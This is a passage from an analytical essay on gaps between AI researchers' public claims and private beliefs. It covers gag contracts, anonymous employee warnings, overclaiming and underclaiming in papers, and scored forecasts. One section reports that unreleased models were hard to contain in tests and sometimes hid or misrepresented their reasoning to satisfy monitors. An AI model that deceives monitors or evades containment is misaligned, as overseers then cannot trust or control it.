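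Krueger is more confident about the leaders of deep learning. He recalls that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all played down the risk, and suggests they did not want to spoil their success just as their long-neglected methods had started to work. Bengio later said he had wanted to see his work as beneficial, which partly supports this. Hinton's case fits less well, because he already expressed doubt in 2015 that people could control a superior machine. Krueger wrote his account roughly a decade later, when he already knew who had changed their minds, and that knowledge can make earlier positions look simpler than they were.

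### When a contract keeps people quiet

Krueger risked feeling foolish in front of his colleagues, but some company employees have had to consider whether speaking out could get them sued or cost them their savings. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company or reveal that the terms existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many employees made up most of their wealth.

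Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to former employees' shares. He also said the company had never taken any shares back. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that prevented criticism over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to protect staff from retaliation. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because these mainly cover illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

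A contract like OpenAI's can silence a former employee even if her colleagues all agree with her and nobody would laugh at a warning. Her silence therefore reveals little about what she thinks. The contract can hide both doubts about capability and warnings about risk from outsiders, because a former employee who thought the products were much weaker than advertised would have been just as unable to say so.

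OpenAI's withdrawal of the contract terms is also a rough test of how much they had kept former employees from speaking. Two of the former OpenAI employees who signed the letter still stayed anonymous after the withdrawal, as did all four current employees who signed. Their anonymity shows that some pressure remained, but not whether it was legal, professional or social, because the letter mentioned fear of retaliation and the signatories were still bound by confidentiality agreements.

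### Doubts about unreleased models

In November 2026, what employees said anonymously again differed from what their companies said officially. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

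The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that sometimes hid or misrepresented their reasoning to satisfy human monitors. Several employees thought that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were. Others feared that executives would put profit before safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility began in training. It added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. In the quoted replies, neither company denied that employees had these doubts.

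Company leaders were saying something similar in public. In September Anthropic's head of alignment research had written that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", quoting an essay by the company's chief executive. Hundreds of employees had also signed *Pacing the Frontier* under their own names. By late 2026, people at these companies could discuss the general danger openly. The anonymous sources were adding criticism of their bosses and details about unreleased systems, which employees must normally keep confidential. They seem to have stayed anonymous more because of pressure from their employers than because they feared seeming foolish.

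It is harder to say how common these doubts are. Both companies employ thousands of people, and two dozen sources, some of whom may not have been employees, aren't enough to show how many people "many" refers to. Worried employees also have more reason than contented ones to contact a reporter.

According to *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), a commercial survey a month earlier by the firm Movchan Agency found that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity.

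These figures are weak evidence. The headline results omit the number of respondents and how the agency found them, and "AI workers" could mean anyone from a safety researcher to a salesperson. The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, but the headline was that 82% "stay quiet on safety". An engineer who had once let a doubtful accuracy figure pass would count towards the 82%, even if she had never worried about safety. Many people in other industries have probably kept quiet in a meeting too, and without a comparison group the results can't show whether AI is unusual.

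Nearly one in four of the same respondents said that their company overstated what its AI could do, a less dramatic result than the one about silence. If the sample is unreliable on silence, it is equally unreliable on overstatement.

### Leavers and stayers

Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, but they may also have left because they held unusual opinions. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and 200 of them think its safety work is inadequate. In one year, 20% of the worried employees and 5% of the others leave, which is 40 people from each group. If half of the worried leavers and a tenth of the others talk to journalists, the journalists will hear from 20 worried people and four others. About 83% of the former employees they interview will be worried, compared with 20% of the original staff.

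Interviews can also understate researchers' concern. Worried employees may stay because they think they can make the company safer, or because they can't afford to give up their shares. A reporter who spoke only to staff approved by the company would then hear too little concern. The best check is to compare what one person said before and after leaving. If the later statement is more alarming, the person may have become freer to speak, seen new evidence or come to resent the former employer. Private notes from the earlier period would help to tell these apart. Resigning is also evidence of sincerity, because the person gives something up, but it is weaker evidence of how many colleagues agree.

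The pressure to make promises is the best documented in the interviews of the pressures that might separate researchers' public claims from their beliefs. Several of Galanos's interviewees described their own dealings with funders, and one could name the exact promise that reviewers had wanted. Contractual pressure is also well documented, because the agreements were in writing and OpenAI acknowledged and changed them. The New York interviews directly record boundary-work in how people described their rivals.

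The evidence that colleagues' disapproval silences researchers is weaker. Krueger documents the disapproval, but he and Russell both kept talking. Showing that disapproval changed what people said would require a researcher to admit hiding a view for fear of her colleagues. Russell's account of senior colleagues who confided in him comes closest, but it is second-hand. The health researchers' modesty and the politeness of the strangers Krueger describes could mean that people hid their views, but they fit equally well with people saying what they thought.

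None of this testimony includes a clear case of Morris's honest adviser, who withholds a true warning so that people will trust her next one. It also doesn't establish pluralistic ignorance about risk, because nobody compared these researchers' guesses about their colleagues' beliefs with the colleagues' actual beliefs.

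## Overclaiming and underclaiming in research papers and announcements

Readers can compare a research paper's claims with the data published alongside them, whereas they have to take an interviewee's account of hype partly on trust. The comparison doesn't reveal what the authors privately believed.

### Four ways to overclaim

In 2018, with deep learning booming, two machine-learning researchers renewed the complaints that Drew McDermott had made in 1976. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, described four bad habits:

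- Presenting speculation as explanation. The inventors of batch normalisation, a popular technique for training neural networks, said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", a term they never defined precisely. Later work cast doubt on this, but other researchers had already repeated it as well known.
- Hiding where an improvement came from. Researchers often change several things at once and credit the cleverest. One team found that a series of gains credited to new network designs had really come from better tuning of the settings.
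- "Mathiness", or using mathematics to impress. An experienced colleague once told Lipton that his paper needed more equations, because equations tend to convince reviewers.
- Misusing language. A program that classified skin cancers at "dermatologist level" had only labelled test images similar to those in its training data, whereas dermatologists have to deal with whatever comes through the door.

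Lipton and Steinhardt's "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" suggests that the habits it criticizes may be spreading because reviewers are overworked and because strong results seem to excuse weak arguments. In Lipton's experience, investors also liked start-ups whose research had been in the news.

Lipton and Steinhardt took examples from their own papers and those of well-established researchers, to avoid embarrassing students. Their examples therefore show that good researchers overclaim, but not how often. They also show that overclaiming doesn't have to sound boastful, because an unnecessary theorem makes a paper look more rigorous while exaggerating how well its authors understand their results.

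### Counting promotional words

*Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (Rangarajan and Krishnan, 2026) measured boastful language directly in the abstracts of 24,772 papers from NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences. Words from a list of sensational terms rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024. That is an increase of about 50%, but it adds roughly one word to a 200-word abstract. The rate rose more slowly in preprints on subjects other than machine learning. The gap widened after late 2022, when AI writing assistants became widely available, and Rangarajan and Krishnan suspect that these tools amplify hype.

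The word list comes from a study of American medical grant applications. According to *Hype or not?* (2025), its compilers looked for adjectives, such as "critical" and "fundamental", that express a positive judgement and that a writer could remove or replace without losing meaning. Some of these words also have technical uses in machine learning, as in "critical point", a place where a function's slope is zero. The count also can't show whether claims became less accurate, since researchers may have used stronger words partly because they had stronger results.

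The trend extends beyond AI. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) cites an analysis of about 2.4 million abstracts from biomedical research funded by the US government, in which promotional adjectives became significantly more common between 1985 and 2020.

### Patterns that look like understanding

*Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) examines a more specific kind of overclaiming. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave place names to the language model Llama 2 and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They then used a linear probe, a simple regression, to predict each place's latitude and longitude from those numbers. Because the predictions were good, they claimed that language models had learned literal maps of the world, and their manuscript went viral.

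Altmeyer and colleagues showed that much simpler systems also produce meaningful-looking patterns. They built a small neural network with random connections, left it untrained, and gave it data about places in ten leading football nations, including blurred coordinates and many irrelevant random numbers. A probe of the network's activations still recovered the places' rough positions on a map.

They also applied principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising many variables with a few, to interest rates on US government bonds. The first two summary variables closely tracked the average rate and the gap between long-term and short-term rates. Economists use that gap to judge where the economy is heading, but nobody thinks principal component analysis understands economics.

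In their best test, Altmeyer and colleagues used a small language model that other researchers had trained to classify statements by the US central bank. A probe of this model could predict inflation to some extent, though not significantly better than a simple forecasting formula. The team then made up sentences about rising and falling numbers of birds. The probe predicted higher inflation for sentences about rising numbers and lower inflation for sentences about falling numbers, although the effect was somewhat weaker than for sentences about prices.

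The bird test suggests that the probe had picked up words about rising and falling in general. The comparison between the untrained network and Llama 2 is weaker evidence, because the researchers put the coordinates into the untrained network's input themselves. The researchers reply that Llama 2's training text probably contained coordinates too. Their experiments show that a successful probe is poor evidence of understanding, but they don't show that Llama 2 lacked a useful internal map. Gurnee and Tegmark made more careful claims in a revised version of their paper.

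### Silence about harm

A paper can also mislead by leaving something out. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied the 100 most-cited papers published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at NeurIPS and ICML, another leading conference. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence, and two people independently coded 40% of the papers. Ninety-eight of the papers made no reference to possible negative effects, one mentioned the possibility and one discussed it.

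These papers rarely discussed benefits to society either. Sixty-eight mentioned no social need, and only four made a rigorous case that their work would meet one. Nearly all stressed performance instead. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) used software to analyse 226,600 abstracts and found a similar emphasis on performance, generalisability and novelty in AI. The lack of attention to benefits makes it unlikely that most papers left out harms to conceal them, because authors who wanted to hide harms would presumably have advertised benefits. The researchers seem to have been writing for reviewers who asked about neither.

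In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact. According to *AI Ethics Statements*, NeurIPS replaced the requirement with a checklist a year later. When ICML introduced its own requirement, it gave authors a ready-made sentence to use if they had little to add. *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024) quotes the sentence, which said that the work had many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

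*Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) reviews earlier studies of such statements. The studies found that authors often wrote very little, or emphasised benefits and avoided discussing risks, possibly because they were thinking about how reviewers would judge them. If so, they were understating risks to protect their standing, but the studies also found that many authors didn't know how to predict the consequences of theoretical work.

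Newer counts show that research on AI's social effects is fairly common. Markus and colleagues found that 12% of 101,919 AI papers from 2014 to 2024 mainly addressed a question about society, with no clear trend over time. Among papers by teams of only computer scientists, the figure was 8%. The count includes papers on beneficial uses, such as healthcare, as well as on harms.

For *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 abstracts from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025. The share of papers on AI safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, while the share on AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7%. Only 11% of the safety abstracts mentioned harm to people, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts. Across both groups, 3,532 abstracts mentioned such harm, about 5% of all the abstracts classified. The true share is probably a little higher, because Silva didn't check the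 other abstracts for mentions of harm.

The 11% is slightly low because Silva's rules did not count a reference to catastrophic risk alone as harm to people. A paper on preventing an AI takeover could therefore fall among the other 89%, but there were hardly any such papers: research on controlling AI systems, deception by them, their dangerous capabilities and biological risk made up only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers. In Grace's 2023 survey, more than a third of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Few people would guess from the abstracts that this concern was so common, though much research on catastrophic risk appears outside these conferences.

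Researchers also decide what counts as "safety". Of the 254 papers Silva found that focused on race, only three described racial harm in terms of safety. Even researchers who showed that toxic-language filters harmed speakers of African American English presented this as an ethical problem rather than a safety one.

Birhane and colleagues measured whether authors discuss the dangers of their own work, and none of the newer counts measures this. More researchers now study harm, but that doesn't show that other researchers have become more candid.

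### Bowman's argument about underclaiming

Some researchers also underclaim, making AI systems look weaker than they are. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) gave examples from natural language processing, often from papers by respected colleagues.

One cause of underclaiming is outdated evidence. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to a reading test. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the original test and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019 a newer system had scored 69 on that version, cutting the error rate by about half. In 2020 researchers were still citing the 2017 result as evidence of a weakness in "current deep learning systems".

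Bowman also looked at ten papers on the limitations of language models from a 2021 conference. None of them covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, a Google model from 2018. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT scored slightly below chance, while a later model of very similar design scored 96%. Careful analysis takes time, so some delay is reasonable. But readers of the recent literature will see new models' successes beside old models' failures, and may wrongly conclude that the successes aren't real.

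Adversarial tests cause a different error. To build one, people try questions on an AI system and keep those it gets wrong. Suppose a system answers 990 of 1,000 questions correctly. A researcher who makes a new test from the other ten can truthfully report a score of 0%. Similar systems will probably do badly on it too. Even a careful person could score 0% on a test made only of questions where she disagreed with the majority. These tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but the score is weak evidence of a system's general ability. Bowman found researchers using low scores on one such test to claim that language models ignore negation.

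Researchers also cited a philosophical argument as if it predicted how well a system trained only on text would translate or answer questions. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had argued in 2020 that such a system can't learn meaning, which they defined as a relation between language and something outside it. Bowman accepts this under their definition, but points out that it doesn't predict how well the system will perform those tasks.

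Bowman thinks underclaiming meets less resistance than hype. Reviewers already look for overclaiming, and most authors have learned to avoid it, whereas a negative claim can pass as modesty. Good test scores had also led to so many disappointments that scepticism seemed sensible. This is plausible, but Bowman doesn't count how often reviewers object to either kind of error. Lipton and Steinhardt describe reviewers who were easily impressed by equations, so reviewers probably catch some forms of overclaiming much better than others.

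Researchers may underclaim out of self-interest as well as modesty. A researcher who offers a fix for a weakness benefits from saying that the weakness still exists. In one of Bowman's examples, two researchers justified a new training technique by saying that meaning can't be learned from text, although their technique also used only text. Such a claim understates what the field has achieved and makes the researchers' own paper seem more important. This kind of underclaiming is poor evidence that researchers are too cautious.

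Bowman worries mainly that underclaiming can hide risk. For example, a company might use biased software to sort job applications. If researchers tell its managers that the software doesn't understand language, but the managers can see that it does what they want, they may also ignore an accurate warning about the bias. Similarly, governments can't prepare for powerful AI if experts keep telling them that AI progress is an illusion. He adds that if fears of catastrophe are unfounded, an accurate account of what AI can do would help show that too.

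He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. He deliberately suggests no equivalent rule for successes, because developers try to keep a model's successes and fix its failures in the next generation.

### Why hype may still be the larger problem

Bowman agrees that hype is real and harmful. The best argument that hype matters more than underclaiming is that people buy and use AI systems because of inflated claims. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* gives the example of a diagnostic tool that works on scans from one hospital but fails at another. Developers have also claimed to predict criminality from people's physical features, although the two may have no causal connection. The seller profits immediately, and customers, regulators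 and outside researchers then have to find the faults, often without proper access to the system. Private investment in AI was 18 times higher in 2022 than in 2013, so exaggerating could be very profitable.

This argument is strong for particular products but weaker as a guide to what the best AI systems can do. The same article, published in 2024, underclaims when it cites a 2019 source to state that only a handful of prototype driverless cars had been tested on public roads. By 2024, Waymo was selling driverless rides to the public in Phoenix and San Francisco.

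### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple published "The Illusion of Thinking", a study of reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The study tested them on four puzzles that could be made gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. In a river-crossing puzzle, several pairs of people must cross in a small boat, with rules about who may be together. The other two involved swapping checkers and rearranging blocks.

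On the easiest puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but above a certain difficulty both kinds scored zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to reason at shorter length, although the token limit allowed more. Gary Marcus asked whether this was a "knockout blow" for large language models.

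Critics objected within days. In the best-known reply, which listed the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author, Alex Lawsen pointed out that the Tower of Hanoi with *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 32,767 moves for 15 discs. If each move takes about ten tokens (the short pieces of text that language models produce), the full list needs about 330,000 tokens. The limit in Apple's tests was about 64,000, so even a perfect reasoner would have failed. But newer models could write a short program that solved the 15-disc puzzle. Lawsen also noted that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Apple's team had included such cases and marked the models wrong for not solving them.

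These objections don't explain all the failures. The models were already failing at the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs, which takes 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens. One model could solve the five-disc version, which takes 31 moves, but not a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Lawsen later described his reply as a joke that had gone viral, and acknowledged mistakes in it.

A sudden collapse can also come from a small, constant error rate. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, however many discs the puzzle has, and one mistake ruins the solution. It will then solve the five-disc puzzle 73% of the time, the seven-disc puzzle 28% of the time and the ten-disc puzzle almost never.

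The results in Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking" support the limited claim that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures step by step. They don't show that the models' reasoning was an illusion, as the title suggests, because a person who understands a puzzle can still make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves.

### OpenAI's announcements in mathematics

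In October 2025 Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's work on science, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. In fact, it had found existing papers that solved them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website tracking the hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom had listed the ten problems as open only because he didn't know of a solution.

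Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing, and Yann LeCun mocked OpenAI. Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicised the results, acknowledged that the solutions came from the literature but said that finding them was difficult. He had a point, since Bloom knew the problems well and had missed those papers. The exaggeration drew attention away from the model's useful ability to find them.

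Less than a year later, AI really was solving major open problems. The Fields medallists who declared in September 2026 that the real goal was understanding weren't underclaiming, because they conceded that AI could do this and disputed its value. A new proof couldn't refute their view, as it could the claim that AI can't solve hard problems.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven, mostly from a single prompt. That is an extraordinary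 result, but the number 372 alone does not show how often the model failed.

### How quickly others corrected the claims

| Claim | Direction | Time until a public correction | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems (2025) | Inflated | About a day | Weil deleted the post |
| Three of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts (2026) | Inflated | One day | OpenAI withdrew them |
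| Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking" (2025) | Deflated | Days | Apple did not withdraw the paper |
| Why batch normalisation works (2015) | Inflated | About three years | Researchers kept repeating the explanation |
| Current models fail as those of 2017 did (2020) | Deflated | About a year | Bowman criticised the citations |

The withdrawn manuscripts may not count as overclaiming, since a sign error is a mistake, not an exaggeration. In the other cases, how long a claim lasted depended more on where it appeared than on whether it was an overclaim or an underclaim. Critics responded within days to prominent announcements of both kinds. The two claims inside technical papers lasted much longer, whether or not they made the field look good.

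A prominent claim about particular problems is easy to check, and somebody often has a reason to check it. Bloom could use his knowledge of his own website, and anyone could count the moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Nobody has the same reason to check a passing sentence about the limits of neural networks. Reviewers mostly judge the new result, and later authors copy the citation.

Weil had to retract his claim as rivals publicly mocked him, while Apple's researchers kept their paper and much of their argument. This was partly fair, because Weil's claim was false and most of Apple's data were sound. But nobody seems to have ridiculed the researchers who cited outdated failures, although some of their claims were wrong too. If that difference is typical, researchers who care what their colleagues think have more to fear from overclaiming than from underclaiming. Five hand-picked cases can't show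 that it is typical. Testing that would require a random sample of false claims of both kinds, with a record of how long each claim lasted and what happened to the person who made it.

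## Public claims and forecasts checked against what happened

A dated forecast is easier to check than most claims in a paper, because everyone eventually learns whether it was right. If researchers bend their forecasts to protect their standing, their errors should lean in one direction. Fear of seeming wild would lead them to underestimate the pace of AI progress, and the need to attract money would lead them to overestimate it. Their public forecasts should also differ from their private ones. This comparison matters as much as the direction of the errors, because researchers who are equally wrong in public and in private have probably just misjudged the technology.

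### Old predictions of human-level AI

The best-known collection of old AI forecasts contains 257 predictions going back to the 1950s. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Of the 62 they classed as expert predictions, 21 gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead. One explanation they discuss is that such a date is near enough to make the speaker's work seem important but too far off to embarrass the speaker during their career. They found no support for the rival theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the speaker's expected death.

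Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012. Their timelines were about as long as those of the others, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that newer predictions contained the same errors. But a prediction could have failed by then only if its date had passed, which excludes, for example, a 1970 prediction that AI would take a century. The failed group was therefore bound to skew toward short timelines.

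Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column seems to have recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the speaker's actual field. AGI researchers placed AGI 10 to 25 years ahead in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. The samples are small, but the people most likely to name a convenient date were those whose work depended on AGI being within reach. They may have exaggerated, or chosen that work because they already expected AGI soon.

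### Who publishes a date

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that optimists are more likely to join a field, and that the most optimistic AI researchers are more likely to work on AGI. In the predictions it examines, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median researcher elsewhere in AI. AGI researchers were a much smaller group, but they made 13 of the 41 predictions recorded since 2000, so averaging those predictions would give a few unusually optimistic people almost a third of the weight. AI Impacts acknowledges that AGI researchers might have predicted earlier dates because they knew more.

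People who expect AI soon have more reason to talk about it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out that they have something surprising to say and are more concerned about the consequences. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the others may leave it out, so a reader may find only early dates.

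Record-keepers can make this worse. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The collection originally listed Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction and omitted Kapor's.

AI Impacts compared published predictions with surveys of similar people. The surveys gave median dates up to two decades later, and roughly one decade later on average. The comparison made little attempt to control for other differences, and AI Impacts thinks publication bias probably accounts for less than a decade of the gap. If fear of seeming wild had been the main influence on the published dates, they would have been later than the survey dates. Commercial or professional exaggeration could explain why they were earlier, but so could optimists speaking publicly more often, even if everyone was sincere.

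The same effect may have exaggerated AI's reputation for overpromising. Simon and Newell's forecasts became famous, but when Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. His survey covered about ten times as many people as there are surviving public predictions from before 1980. AI Impacts accepts that a few very early forecasts were unreasonably optimistic, but disputes the common view that this was true of past AI forecasts in general.

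### Milestones in the confidential surveys

Grace's surveys of AI researchers asked about particular tasks as well as human-level AI, so some of the forecasts can now be checked. Levermore (2023) did this for the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey. He estimated that researchers had expected about nine of them to be feasible by early 2023, and judged that ten were feasible.

He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.27 if they had expected every task to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything that much sooner. On this evidence, their forecasts were neither too early nor too late overall.

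Although the average doesn't show it, researchers erred in both directions. AI had advanced faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. In 2016 the median respondent gave an even chance that a robot could fold laundry as well as a person within five and a half years, and that a program could beat people at Angry Birds within four. Levermore found that neither had happened by 2023. The median respondent also gave an even chance that AI would prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals within 50 years, but AI was solving major open problems within ten.

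These judgements are partly subjective. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites high-school history essays as a task that researchers thought was still years away in mid-2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Levermore still marked the task as unmet in February 2023, under a strict standard that required a laboratory to have met the milestone publicly.

In 2023, seven years after the first survey, researchers still greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. According to Grace and colleagues, they gave AI an even chance of solving a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each, within about 27 years. Three years later, mathematicians had used AI to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The researchers had given their forecast confidentially, so fear of colleagues' ridicule is a poor explanation for their mistake.

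Forecasts of high-level machine intelligence, which would outdo people at every task, changed abruptly:

| Survey year | Year by which respondents gave a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2047 |

The forecast date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. Predictions for particular tasks moved much less in that last year. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. Researchers seem to have changed their general view of AI more than their estimates of when it would do particular tasks.

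Question wording had an even larger effect than the year of the survey. In 2023, half of the respondents named the year in which they would give a 50% chance, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, which implied 34 years. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the date was 2116. The 13-year shift between surveys is still informative because they used the same mixture of wordings each time. But comparing a survey answer in one wording with an interview in another could easily produce a false gap of decades between private and public opinion.

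### A tournament, and a correction

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 of 172 questions that have known answers. The table shows the probabilities participants had given to the AI progress that later occurred.

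| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts and superforecasters both expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, but they had no general habit of playing down new technology. They were too optimistic about green technology. The median expert thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster thought $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

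The superforecasters made the larger error about AI, although few of them had a reputation among AI researchers to protect. They may have wanted to protect their reputation for sobriety, but a simpler explanation is that they knew less about AI and relied more on the general rule that dramatic change is rare. That rule is usually a good one. Across all the scored questions, individual participants failed to beat an algorithm that predicted no change.

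The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers every month or so. The institute misreported one of the panel's forecasts at first, writing that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Readers pointed out that the survey had instead asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of what had happened.

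The share of the panel that a panellist expects to choose "rapid" can differ a lot from the probability she gives to rapid progress. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it wrongly if it doesn't. Her best answer to the question is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%, although she believes the chance of rapid progress is 20%. If she thought the panel less reliable, the gap would be larger. At least one panellist said he had misread the question, so nobody can be sure which question the others were answering. The institute corrected the wording. The problem affects one of the 18 questions, but journalists would most likely quote that one.

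LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked experts about the Millennium Prize problems in August and September 2025. The median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. A quarter gave 30% or less. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 14 months after the survey.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a year-end forecast that AI nearly reached within weeks. In spring 2026 the institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The figure was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, the evaluation group METR reported 3.1 hours for a new model. Experts had raised their estimates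 of AI's effect on society over the previous nine months, but only slightly. Their median date for a majority of the panel agreeing that AGI exists, if that happens this century, was 2050.

People who expect AGI soon have done well on some similar questions. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, scores forecasts by 421 volunteers, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would be extremely bad for humanity. If alarm had inflated their view of AI's abilities, their forecasts should have been too high. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on research engineering and hard mathematics, a little high on fixing software bugs, and too low on computer use and cybersecurity. They expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025,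 but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

The volunteers overestimated how worried other people would become. The median volunteer expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

### Eight public predictions

Researchers rarely grade their public predictions. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) calculated a Brier score of 0.22 for his predictions and found he did worse where he relied on a few bullish experts. The yearly State of AI Report counts two hits, five partial hits and three misses among its ten predictions from 2025.

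Better-known predictions usually have no score. The table uses the same criteria for predictions that AI would have a particular ability and predictions that it would not. Each was made publicly since 2014 by a named AI researcher or the head of a company building AI, and events have since largely settled whether it was right.

| Speaker | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's self-driving car project, 2015 | His 11-year-old son should not need a driving licence at 16 | Wrong |
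| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | Wrong about five years |
| Elon Musk, 2019 | Tesla will have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Wrong; it had none |
| Christian Szegedy, then at xAI, 2024 | There will be a superhuman AI mathematician in 2026 | Broadly right |
| Rémi Coulom, author of a leading Go program, 2014 | A program will need perhaps ten years to beat the best Go players | Wrong; it took two |
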